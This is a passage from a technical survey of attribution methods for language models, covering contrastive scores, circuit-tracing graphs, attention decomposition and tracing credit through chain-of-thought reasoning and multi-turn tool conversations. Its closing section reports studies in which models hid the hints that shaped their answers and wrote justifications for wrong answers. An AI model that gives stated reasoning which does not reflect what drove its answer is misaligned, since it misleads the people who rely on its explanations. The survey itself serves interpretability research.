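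*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) also scores sentences rather than tokens, because tokens are ambiguous on their own. It gives every prompt sentence a number between 0 and 1, then uses a small threshold to turn that number into a yes or no. A sentence just above the threshold therefore looks the same as a decisive one, and the result can't show that a sentence opposed the output.

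### Signs, short lists and colours

Many displays show only positive scores, so readers don't see the evidence against the output. The three fragments above add up to 1.0 if the software drops negative scores before merging, but 0.4 if it drops them afterward.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the negative scores matter most. A user asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B writes a comma anyway. The scores measure how much each word of the prompt favors a comma there over "and". The word "commas" in the instruction has a clearly negative score in the larger Qwen3-4B, meaning that it pushes against writing one, but not in the small model. A display without negative scores would leave the word blank for the larger model and hide the instruction's influence.

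Showing only the top few words preserves their ranking but hides how much credit the others have. A list with scores of 3, 2 and 1 looks the same whether the remaining words' scores add up to 0.5 or 20. A short list therefore doesn't show that the other words had no effect, though it may be enough for deciding what to edit. In tests by Tan and colleagues, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough on average to stop the model from making its error.

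Software often chooses the colours by dividing every score by the largest one. This preserves the ratios within a prompt but discards the sizes, so scores of 0.02 and 0.01 look the same as scores of 2 and 1. Every prompt gets at least one word in the strongest colour, even if no word mattered much.

An attention sink, such as the marker at the start of a text, can make the words in a heatmap hard to read. If the marker scores 8 and two words score 2 and 1, the words appear at 25% and 12.5% of full strength. Tan and colleagues leave such special tokens out of the scaling, which raises the words to 100% and 50%. This makes the words readable but hides the fact that the marker had most of the credit. They colour the omitted tokens grey, so the reader can at least see that something is missing. Because each heatmap has its own scale, a darker blue on "commas" in one model's heatmap doesn't prove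 a larger effect than in another's. Printing the numbers beside the colour scale would solve this.

### Why this word and not that one?

Contrastive targets, such as "barking" rather than "crying", simplify the question before any scores exist. If $t$ is the word the model wrote and $f$ is the alternative, called the foil, the target score is

$$\Delta z = z_t - z_f = h \cdot (u_t - u_f).$$

Here $h$ is the final vector that the model turns into logits, and $u_t$ and $u_f$ are the two words' vectors in the unembedding matrix. In an invented example, "from" adds 3.0 to the logit of "barking" and 2.9 to that of "crying", while "dog" adds 1.2 to the logit of "barking" and lowers that of "crying" by 0.3. "From" has the higher score for "barking" alone, but the contrastive scores are 0.1 for "from" and 1.5 for "dog".

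Yin and Neubig applied contrastive scoring to three methods. For gradient times input and leave-one-out, the contrastive score is the difference between the ordinary scores for the target and the foil. For the gradient norm, one has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. If the gradients are (3, 0) for the target and (3, 1) for the foil, their L1 norms are 3 and 4, but the norm of their difference is 1.

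The explanation depends on the foil, so someone has to choose a sensible one. Yin and Neubig grouped thousands of foils by the scores they produced and found that similar words often fell into the same group. With "he" as the target, for example, one group consisted of female pronouns. One well-chosen foil may therefore represent a whole group.

They also tested whether the contrast helps people. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a text and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 gave a higher probability. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

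| Explanation | All cases | GPT-2 was right | GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 |
| Leave-one-out, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions did significantly better, after allowing for differences between participants and between word pairs. But the gains are small, and both are less than the standard error of a simple comparison between two rows, which is about 2.4 points with 800 guesses per row. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful, students with contrastive scores barely did better than chance.

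### Contrastive scores on real failures

Tan and colleagues used contrastive targets to look for the causes of 926 failures by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The failures came from four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, GAIA2 for long tasks with tools, MATH for mathematics and EvalPlus for programming. The GAIA2 inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens. The procedure was:

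1. Find the first wrong token. Four language models each propose one, and people check the cases where at least two of them agree.
2. Look among the most probable alternatives for a token that puts the response back on a correct course when it replaces the wrong one.
3. Keep the case only if the wrong token's logit is higher by more than 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable as the alternative.
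4. Use AttnLRP to divide the logit difference among the preceding tokens.

Only 17 to 41% of the failures on each benchmark, about 196 in total, passed the first three steps. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone seemed to explain most of these. Usually a relevant word had too little influence, as in the comma example, but sometimes an irrelevant word had too much. In one programming task, the model had to list the even digits between two numbers, which could be given in either order. It began the range with "(a" where "(min" would have been correct, and an earlier "(a" in the prompt had a high score.

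When the heatmap didn't help explain an output, Tan and colleagues drew a graph of how credit passes between positions from layer to layer. In one case, the model had finished repeating a request and should have written a double angle bracket next, but it wrote "First", the word that had opened an instruction in the prompt. The prompt's brackets counted strongly against "First", but not enough to outweigh its support. The graph showed the brackets catching up around layer 16, before "First" gained more in later layers. It shows where in the model the two competed, but doesn't explain why the model chose "First".

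The graph left many of the MATH failures unexplained. For example, when Qwen3-0.6B was writing the value of $(1.0175)^{20}$ and had reached 1.4, it preferred 0 as the next digit, although 1 is correct. Token scores can show that the model used 1.0175 and 20, but not how it calculated with them. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such an error may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

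These results show that contrastive scores can help with debugging, but the results probably overstate how often they do. The analysis left out almost four fifths of the failures, and the researchers themselves judged which words should have mattered.

Larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the small model's IFEval errors, and their scores became more negative. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. Part of the shift is arithmetic, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference, which has to fall when a model comes to prefer the correct token. The change in the instruction's score from non-negative to clearly negative is more informative, although the scores of the other parts of the text fell too.

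### Putting the scores into words

Some tools replace the scores with sentences. The simplest fill a fixed template with the top tokens. *EvalxNLP* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to write the sentences, but only to describe the scores, because the language model's own explanation of the decision could be unfaithful.

More fluent text isn't necessarily more useful. Hong and Roth also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the top-scoring evidence as one concise sentence. This raised the share of GPT-5-mini's predictions that were exactly correct by only 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points, far less than the template that quoted the top sentence. The gap may come more from lost detail than from style, since the template kept the source's full wording.

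The wording can also add reasons that the scores don't contain. A contrastive score of 1.5 for "dog" supports saying that "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying". If a language model turns this into "The model chose 'barking' because it knows that dogs bark", it has added an explanation of why "dog" had that effect. The explanation sounds plausible, so a reader is unlikely to question it.

Van Den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied this problem for decisions based on tables of personal data. They trained classifiers for four kinds of decision, such as refusing a loan, and computed SHAP values for 100 people per dataset who had received an unfavourable decision. Five language models then wrote explanations from each person's data and three largest SHAP values. One explanation told a loan applicant that 48 months was "dramatically longer"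 than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The prompt supplied that average, but the SHAP value shows only how much the length of the loan affected the prediction, not whether a shorter loan would have been approved.

The classifiers never used protected attributes such as sex, age or race, so these attributes couldn't affect the SHAP values. Yet when the prompt disclosed them, the language models explained less to some groups or described their cases more negatively. These differences can't have come from the scores, and withholding the attributes mostly removed them. Certain values in a person's data also led the language models to make plausible but false statements. Those values were more common in some groups, so the errors were too. The experiment didn't use token scores, but a language model that rewrites token scores is also given the prompt, and could introduce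 similar differences and errors.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) checks written explanations against the scores. A language model extracts the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each feature, and software compares them with the SHAP table. This catches a text that presents a favourable feature as unfavourable. It doesn't catch an invented mechanism, because adding a claim like "it knows that dogs bark" doesn't change any feature's rank, sign or value. A text can also match the table when the scores themselves are unfaithful.

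### Readable steps inside the model

Circuit tracing tries to show the steps between "dog" and "barking" that a list of words leaves out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something a person can name, such as "the first letter of this word". If $x^{\ell}$ is the running vector in layer $\ell$, the features' activations $a^{\ell}$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

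$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. The transcoder is trained to match the real MLP outputs with few active features. Usually about a hundred are active at each position.

Even with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's for only about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an "error node" and hold the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed. With these fixed, the direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times a constant, $a_s w_{s \to t}$, and the direct effects on a feature add up to its input before the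 threshold.

The result is an attribution graph, which links tokens to features and features to the output. (Tan and colleagues' graphs link whole vectors, and Walker and Ewetz use the name for links between pieces of generated text.) For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features for writing its first letter, and these activate features for writing "DAG". The graph is much more informative than highlighting the three words.

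Two scores measure how much the error nodes leave unexplained. The replacement score is the share of influence from tokens to output that passes through no error node. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error nodes. With ten million features in the 18-layer model, the replacement score averaged 0.61, so about 39% of the influence passed through at least one error node. The completeness score averaged 0.80. For a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

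Making a graph small enough to read loses more. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared four pruning thresholds:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then group similar features by hand and name each group, which Ameisen and colleagues say probably loses information too. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates much of this grouping. Ameisen and colleagues say their published accounts simplify an understanding that is already partial.

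The graphs predict some of what happens in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature and measured the change in another, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. But after a change, the responses of the substitute and the original diverged more with each layer. It is therefore best to treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features in the original model.

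Later work has reduced the unexplained part only a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with a fixed number per layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons. With 10 to 100 active units, these graphs had replacement scores at least as high as those from one type of transcoder, but lower than those from another. A graph that includes all the model's neurons gets a perfect score, so a high score means little unless the graph is also small enough to read.

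In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of a model's internal parts. At each training step, they leave a random number of the top-ranked parts mostly unchanged, move the others towards the values they take on a different prompt, and adjust the ranking to help preserve the original answer. When the parts are features, the method also scores the remainder that the features don't explain, so it can be ranked against them.

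### Explaining where attention goes

Holding the attention weights fixed can leave out the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that the first "Sally" led to the second, not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how the model selected 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say the graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

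Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap by splitting up the query–key score. They write the vectors at the reading position $q$ and at the position $k$ it attends to as sums of features, plus a constant and an error. Leaving out the constant, the error and the usual scaling, the score is

$$x_q^{\mathsf T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\mathsf T} W_{QK}\, v_j ,$$

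where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features' activations at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their vectors, and $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of features. If their activations are 2 and 1.5 and the matrix gives the pair a value of 0.8, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. The method also calculates how much each attention head contributes to each link in the graph.

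For "Aunt Sally", the important heads respond to features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from what these heads could read at "Sally", the model named other aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer. Both experiments changed the original model's output, which is good evidence that the pairs matter.

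The method explains the score for each position, but attention depends on how the scores compare, and researchers must search by hand for what kept the other scores low. Error nodes also hid how the model had produced the "correct answer" feature. Because the method uses a different kind of feature, effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses fixed attention and notes that its graphs don't account for the features' effect on attention patterns.

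The score can also be split by something other than features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space that queries and keys share into a few readable components, and attributes high attention scores to queries and keys that align within them.

Another option is to simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the graph involved five heads instead of more than forty. But the simpler graph describes the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may reach the same word differently.

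## Where does the credit go when the model reasons in writing first?

Circuit tracing follows the computation behind a single output token. Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and each token becomes an input for the tokens after it. If a model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "12", it can copy the number from the line above. An attribution for the answer then gives most of the credit to the model's own "12" and little to the 3 and the 4 in the prompt.

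Some credit reaches the prompt through the reasoning, because attention has mixed information from the prompt into the vectors at those positions. But the software picked "12" from the model's output and looked up its embedding as a new input. A backward pass from the answer ends at that embedding and can't continue into the earlier step that produced "12".

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured where the credit went on a task in which Qwen3-8B had to follow variable assignments through a long text. The written reasoning received about 80% of the answer's credit when it was short and over 90% when it was longer. They also measured recovery, the share of relevant prompt tokens that rank in the top 10% of prompt tokens by credit. It was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first. These figures come from a single example,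 so the typical effect may differ.

### Passing the credit back

Suppose the answer draws 0.9 of its credit from one reasoning token and 0.1 from prompt word A. The reasoning token in turn drew 0.7 of its credit from A and 0.3 from prompt word B. Passing the 0.9 back to the prompt gives

$$A:\; 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.73, \qquad B:\; 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27 .$$

Direct credit was 0.1 for A and zero for B. Comparisons often drop the reasoning's share and rescale the rest to add up to one, which would give A all the credit.

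For a longer response, let $P_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s credit that comes directly from the earlier token $j$, with zeros in the rows of the prompt tokens. The entries of $P^2$ are the credit that travels through one token in between, those of $P^3$ the credit that travels through two, and so on. The total is

$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I-P)^{-1} - I .$$

The sum has finitely many terms because credit only moves to earlier tokens. If each generated token's shares add up to one, the totals that reach the prompt also add up to one. Attention rollout multiplies shares similarly, but across layers.

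Walker and Ewetz published a method of this kind, called CAGE, in December 2025. For each generated unit, it uses an ordinary attribution method to score the contribution of everything before that unit, then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. They tested it with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were repeating facts from a list, solving short arithmetic problems and answering questions that combine several facts (MoreHopQA).

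CAGE did better than direct credit in all 120 comparisons on deletion tests, with average gains of 11 to 16%. For example, with leave-one-out on Qwen3 8B and MoreHopQA, CAGE lowered the area under the deletion curve from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better).

The largest gain, 40% on average, is on a measure called coverage, but it is much weaker evidence. Coverage is the share of necessary prompt sentences whose credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what each would get if they split the credit equally. The arithmetic prompts also contained filler sentences, and in the published example every second sentence is filler. Giving every sentence in such a prompt equal credit, filler included, would score a perfect 1, while the best result in the study was 0.64.

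A full matrix requires a separate attribution for every generated unit, so scoring a 5,000-token response token by token would take 5,000 attributions. Walker and Ewetz reduced the work by scoring sentences instead, but they give no running times.

### Explaining a whole span at once

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, avoids this repetition. A token's value vector is the same whichever later position reads it. In one attention head, the total contribution of token $j$ to a span $S$ of output tokens is therefore

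$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}\, f(x_j) = f(x_j) \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij} ,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's last matrix. The software adds up the attention weights first and handles each long vector only once. It then compares the contribution with the summed output of the span, using the same closeness measure as ALTI.

After scoring the answer this way, FlashTrace treats the reasoning as the new target and weights each reasoning token by the credit it received. In the example with A and B, this second step passes the 0.9 back. The main experiments all run this step only once, so any credit it assigns to earlier reasoning tokens never reaches the prompt. If the reasoning token had drawn 0.2 from A and 0.8 from an earlier reasoning token, A would end up with 0.28 and the other 0.72 would not reach the prompt.

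The results below are recovery percentages for Qwen3-8B on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. IFR (Information Flow Routes) extends ALTI but explains one output token at a time.

| Task | AttnLRP | IFR | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 4 keys | 20.4 | 32.8 | 41.3 |
| Look up 8 keys | 7.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| Follow a variable through 6 assignments | 20.2 | 20.2 | 65.9 |
| Follow a variable through 10 assignments | 17.3 | 15.5 | 51.4 |
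| Combine facts from several passages (HotpotQA) | 18.9 | 26.8 | 38.4 |

FlashTrace's lead is largest where the model has to follow a chain of assignments, which is where one would expect tracing to help. But Pan and colleagues tested the backward step separately only on MoreHopQA, where it made almost no difference. The area under the deletion curve was 0.127 without the step, 0.128 with one step and 0.133 with three. A second measure, which also accounts for the sizes of the scores, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205, although they describe the gain as significant. IFR's area under the deletion curve was 0.146, so FlashTrace's lead on MoreHopQA must come mainly from how it combines the answer's tokens.

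Summing vectors can also hide influence. If a prompt token adds (2, 0) at one output position and (−2, 0) at another, the total is zero and the token gets no credit from that head. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it harm their results. They found that FlashTrace works less well when many tokens each contribute a little, and that formatting tokens sometimes get too much credit.

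The time FlashTrace saves depends on the length of the span. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds on a machine with five large graphics cards, compared with over 38 minutes for IFR. For HotpotQA prompts of 4,096 tokens, it took 9.1 seconds, compared with 12.7 for IFR and 2.6 for AttnLRP. Storing the attention weights takes a lot of memory. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, recomputing the weights when needed cut peak memory use from 35 to 13 gigabytes but made the method 42% slower.

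### Summing over every path

VTRACE, which *Tracing the Evidence* introduced in September 2026, uses the full matrix for models that take in a picture and a question. For each pair of tokens, it measures how much the earlier token's contribution points in the same direction as the total change attention makes at the later one. It first subtracts the average contribution of all the image tokens or all the text tokens, to isolate what is particular to each token. It then sums over all paths with the formula above. Finally, it rescales the image scores to match how much the response depends on the picture as a whole, which it estimates by masking the picture, the text and both.

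In Qwen3-VL-8B, 58% of a generated token's direct credit fell on the 20 tokens just before it. When all paths were included, 75% of the credit fell on tokens further back. The image's share of the answer's credit rose from 0.7% with direct credit to 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths. In one example, the evidence was a police officer's cap, which the reasoning referred to with words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct credit, 51st when the method followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when it summed over all paths.

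The experiments covered four Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE beat seven other methods, including FlashTrace, on all six sets of visual questions. When image and text tokens were ranked together, the area under the deletion curve was 0.187 for the full method and 0.273 for direct credit alone. Following the paths clearly improved the ranking here, unlike in the MoreHopQA test of FlashTrace.

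VTRACE ranks tokens but does not divide credit for the answer into shares. It scales the matrix by its largest entry, so the credit passed back doesn't have to add up to one. In the example with A and B, dividing everything by 0.9 would give totals of 0.89 and 0.33. The final score also counts paths that merely pass through a token, so one path can add to the scores of several tokens.

Once the matrix exists, explaining more of the response takes little extra time. Explaining all generated tokens instead of one span raised the median time from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. At around 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87 for AttnLRP. However, the matrix has an entry for every pair of tokens, which is 9 million entries for 3,000 tokens and 10 billion for 100,000. The paper leaves long texts to future work.

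The deletion tests of FlashTrace and VTRACE measure the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, and the reasoning usually has far more tokens. A method can therefore do well by finding what supported the reasoning as a whole, including parts that the answer never used, which makes both sets of results harder to interpret. DeltaTrace, which beat FlashTrace on most tasks in a later comparison, likewise explains the log-probability of the response instead of tracing credit back from the answer.

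### Removing one step of the reasoning

A simpler way to measure a step's contribution is to remove it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AttriCoT, which splits the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences or steps. It deletes one unit at a time and measures the change in each later unit's average log-probability, keeping the remaining text unchanged.

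One run measures the effect of a deletion on all later units, so the number of runs grows only with the number of units. With 10 prompt sentences and 90 units of output, 100 altered runs cover all 4,905 pairs. AttriCoT then fits a sum with one coefficient for each earlier unit. If it deletes each unit only once and doesn't penalize large coefficients, the coefficients are just the leave-one-out drops.

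Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. They removed up to 20% of the units before a given unit, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far that unit's log-probability fell. AttriCoT did better than Thought Anchors, the closest existing method, in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 231 for a Llama model, compared with 196 for Thought Anchors and 136 for the best attempt to have a language model rank the units itself.

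The test favours AttriCoT because the test and AttriCoT both use deletion and the log-probability of the same unit. Thought Anchors instead measures how far the distribution over possible tokens shifts. Like leave-one-out, AttriCoT can miss redundant units, and reasoning is likely to contain them because models often restate a result. Wei and colleagues tried doubling the number of runs, deleting random pairs of units in the extra ones, but this raised the GSM8K scores by less than 1%.

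AttriCoT leaves the effects as a table of pairs instead of multiplying them along paths, so a reader can see when the model relied on the prompt. Across the problem sets, the prompt mattered most for the first steps, then less, then more again in the middle or later part of the response. Wei and colleagues suggest that models go back to the question to check an answer they have reached, but have not yet tested this explanation.

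### Conversations with several turns

The same problem arises when a model uses tools or talks with someone over many turns. In an example from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), an airline's assistant tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution scores turn 27 highest, but that turn is a tool's confirmation of the cancellation and contains nothing about whether the insurance applies. The assistant had determined that the insurance applied in turn 24, using the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance entry that a tool returned in turn 9.

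Tokengeist repeats the attribution to get back to such sources:

1. Score all earlier sentences for the chosen words, give each turn the score of its best sentence, and keep the three highest-scoring turns.
2. If a turn came from the user or the system, stop there.
3. If it is a tool's result, go to the assistant's turn that called the tool.
4. If the assistant wrote it, explain that whole turn in the same way, up to a depth of eight.

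The method then removes links that score below 85% of the strongest link from the same turn. Tokengeist uses the scores to choose which links to keep but never multiplies them, so the resulting map shows the sources without assigning each a share of the credit.

Tang and colleagues tested this with four open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters on conversations from two benchmarks, ConFETTI and TauBench. On TauBench, recall of the turns where the information first entered the conversation rose from 18% to 87%, averaged over the models and two attention-based scorers. Recall doesn't fall when a method includes extra turns, so the table also shows an F1 score for the links between turns. The table's results are for TauBench with Qwen2.5-7B, except for the text-similarity row, which is averaged over the models.

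| Scores from | Source recall, one pass | Source recall, Tokengeist | Links (F1), one pass | Links (F1), Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 16.0 | 88.5 | 20.6 | 55.0 |
| AT2 | 23.3 | 89.3 | 19.1 | 62.8 |
| AttnTrace (attention on random subsets of the text) | 35.5 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| Text similarity | 39.8 | 76.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

Text similarity doesn't use the internals of the model being explained, yet recursion nearly doubles its recall too. High recall therefore shows that the search reached the right turns, possibly along with many wrong ones. The F1 scores are better evidence, and they show a large gain for only two of these four scorers.

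Language models also wrote the correct answers for this test, and people checked a sample. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's side of the TauBench conversations, but the attention scores came from other models, so the main results measure agreement with a sensible account of where information came from and can't show which turns GPT-4.1 used. Tang and colleagues also had two of the models rewrite the assistant's turns and then explain their own text. Recall rose from 31% to 89% for Llama 3.1 and from 27% to 91% for Qwen2.5. But this check includes only cases where the rewritten conversation preserved the whole chain of sources, which was about 400 of the 3,099 targets for Llama 3.1 and 320 for Qwen2.5.

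In the worst case, the number of attributions is on the order of 3⁸, or 6,561. But Tokengeist adds each turn to the map only once, so a TauBench conversation with the average length of about 27 turns should need at most 27 attributions.

### What multiplication leaves out

Multiplying shares to pass credit back treats every part of a reasoning step as equally important to the answer. Suppose prompt sentence A gives a price and B gives a day, and the model writes "On Tuesday Anna paid 12 euros" before answering "12". If 0.7 of the credit for that step goes to A and 0.3 to B, and 0.9 of the credit for the answer goes to the step, then B gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of the credit for "12", even though changing Tuesday to Friday would not change the answer.

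Smaller units reduce this error. With tokens, "Tuesday" and "12" get separate shares of the credit, and the answer can depend on one without the other. Merging tokens into sentences makes a display easier to read, but it is best done after tracing the credit.

Rescaling the shares to add up to one also hides how strong the effects were, as rescaling a heatmap's colours does. Setting negative scores to zero removes any sentence that counted against a step. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and didn't rescale, some totals grew enormous and others cancelled out. With leave-one-out on Qwen3 8B, the area under the deletion curve rose from 0.186 to 0.214. They present their graph as a simplified model of how influence spreads, and that description fits all these totals.

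### The same response or a new one?

FlashTrace, CAGE, VTRACE and AttriCoT all keep the original response while they explain it. With a different prompt, though, the model might have written different reasoning. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning $r$ that the model could write:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, r) .$$

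Keeping the response fixed means looking at only one term of this sum.

Suppose a prompt asks a model to solve an equation "by factoring", and the model factors 95% of the time with these words and 20% of the time without them, otherwise using a formula. It gets the right answer 98% of the time either way. In a response that factored, the words "by factoring" were important to the reasoning, so tracing credits them for the answer too. But removing the words and letting the model start again would not change the probability of a right answer.

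The score can also understate a word's effect. If removing a word halves the probability of one early reasoning token, the log-probability falls by only 0.69, which is easy to overlook in a response of thousands of tokens. But the model would write that token half as often, and everything after it could change. The usual deletion tests can't detect either error, because they keep the response fixed too.

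Regenerating the response measures the effect on the answer directly. Wei and colleagues describe work by Macar and colleagues, who had models rewrite their reasoning starting from different steps and recorded the distribution of final answers. Regeneration takes much more computation than AttriCoT, which reads an existing response once per removed unit. Testing 40 prompt sentences with 20 new responses each would mean generating 800 responses. Regeneration also doesn't show which earlier step led to which later one.

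### When the reasoning did not decide the answer

An attribution method may credit the written reasoning even if the model didn't need it. A model might work out "12" while reading the question, write the steps anyway, and then copy the result from them. It would be correct to credit the "12" in the steps as the source of the final token, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the steps were necessary.

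Wei and colleagues cite several studies in which models did not mention hints that had influenced their answers, or wrote elaborate justifications for wrong answers that a hint had suggested. They also cite a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which larger models sometimes relied less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones did. Later work by Von Arx and Deng, which they cite too, suggests that reasoning may be more faithful on harder problems. So the reasoning's share of the credit is weak evidence that the model needed it. Changing "12" to "13" in the reasoning would show whether the answer follows the text. Asking for the answer without any reasoning would show whether the model needed the text.

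The clearest explanation of a particular response keeps that response fixed and shows which line of the reasoning the answer came from and which words of the prompt that line came from. The reader can check each link and may notice where the reasoning misread the question. A single heatmap with 0.73 on A and 0.27 on B leaves out the step in between, and its numbers look more exact than the multiplication behind them justifies. Changing the prompt and generating several new responses is a better way to find out whether a different prompt would have changed the answer.
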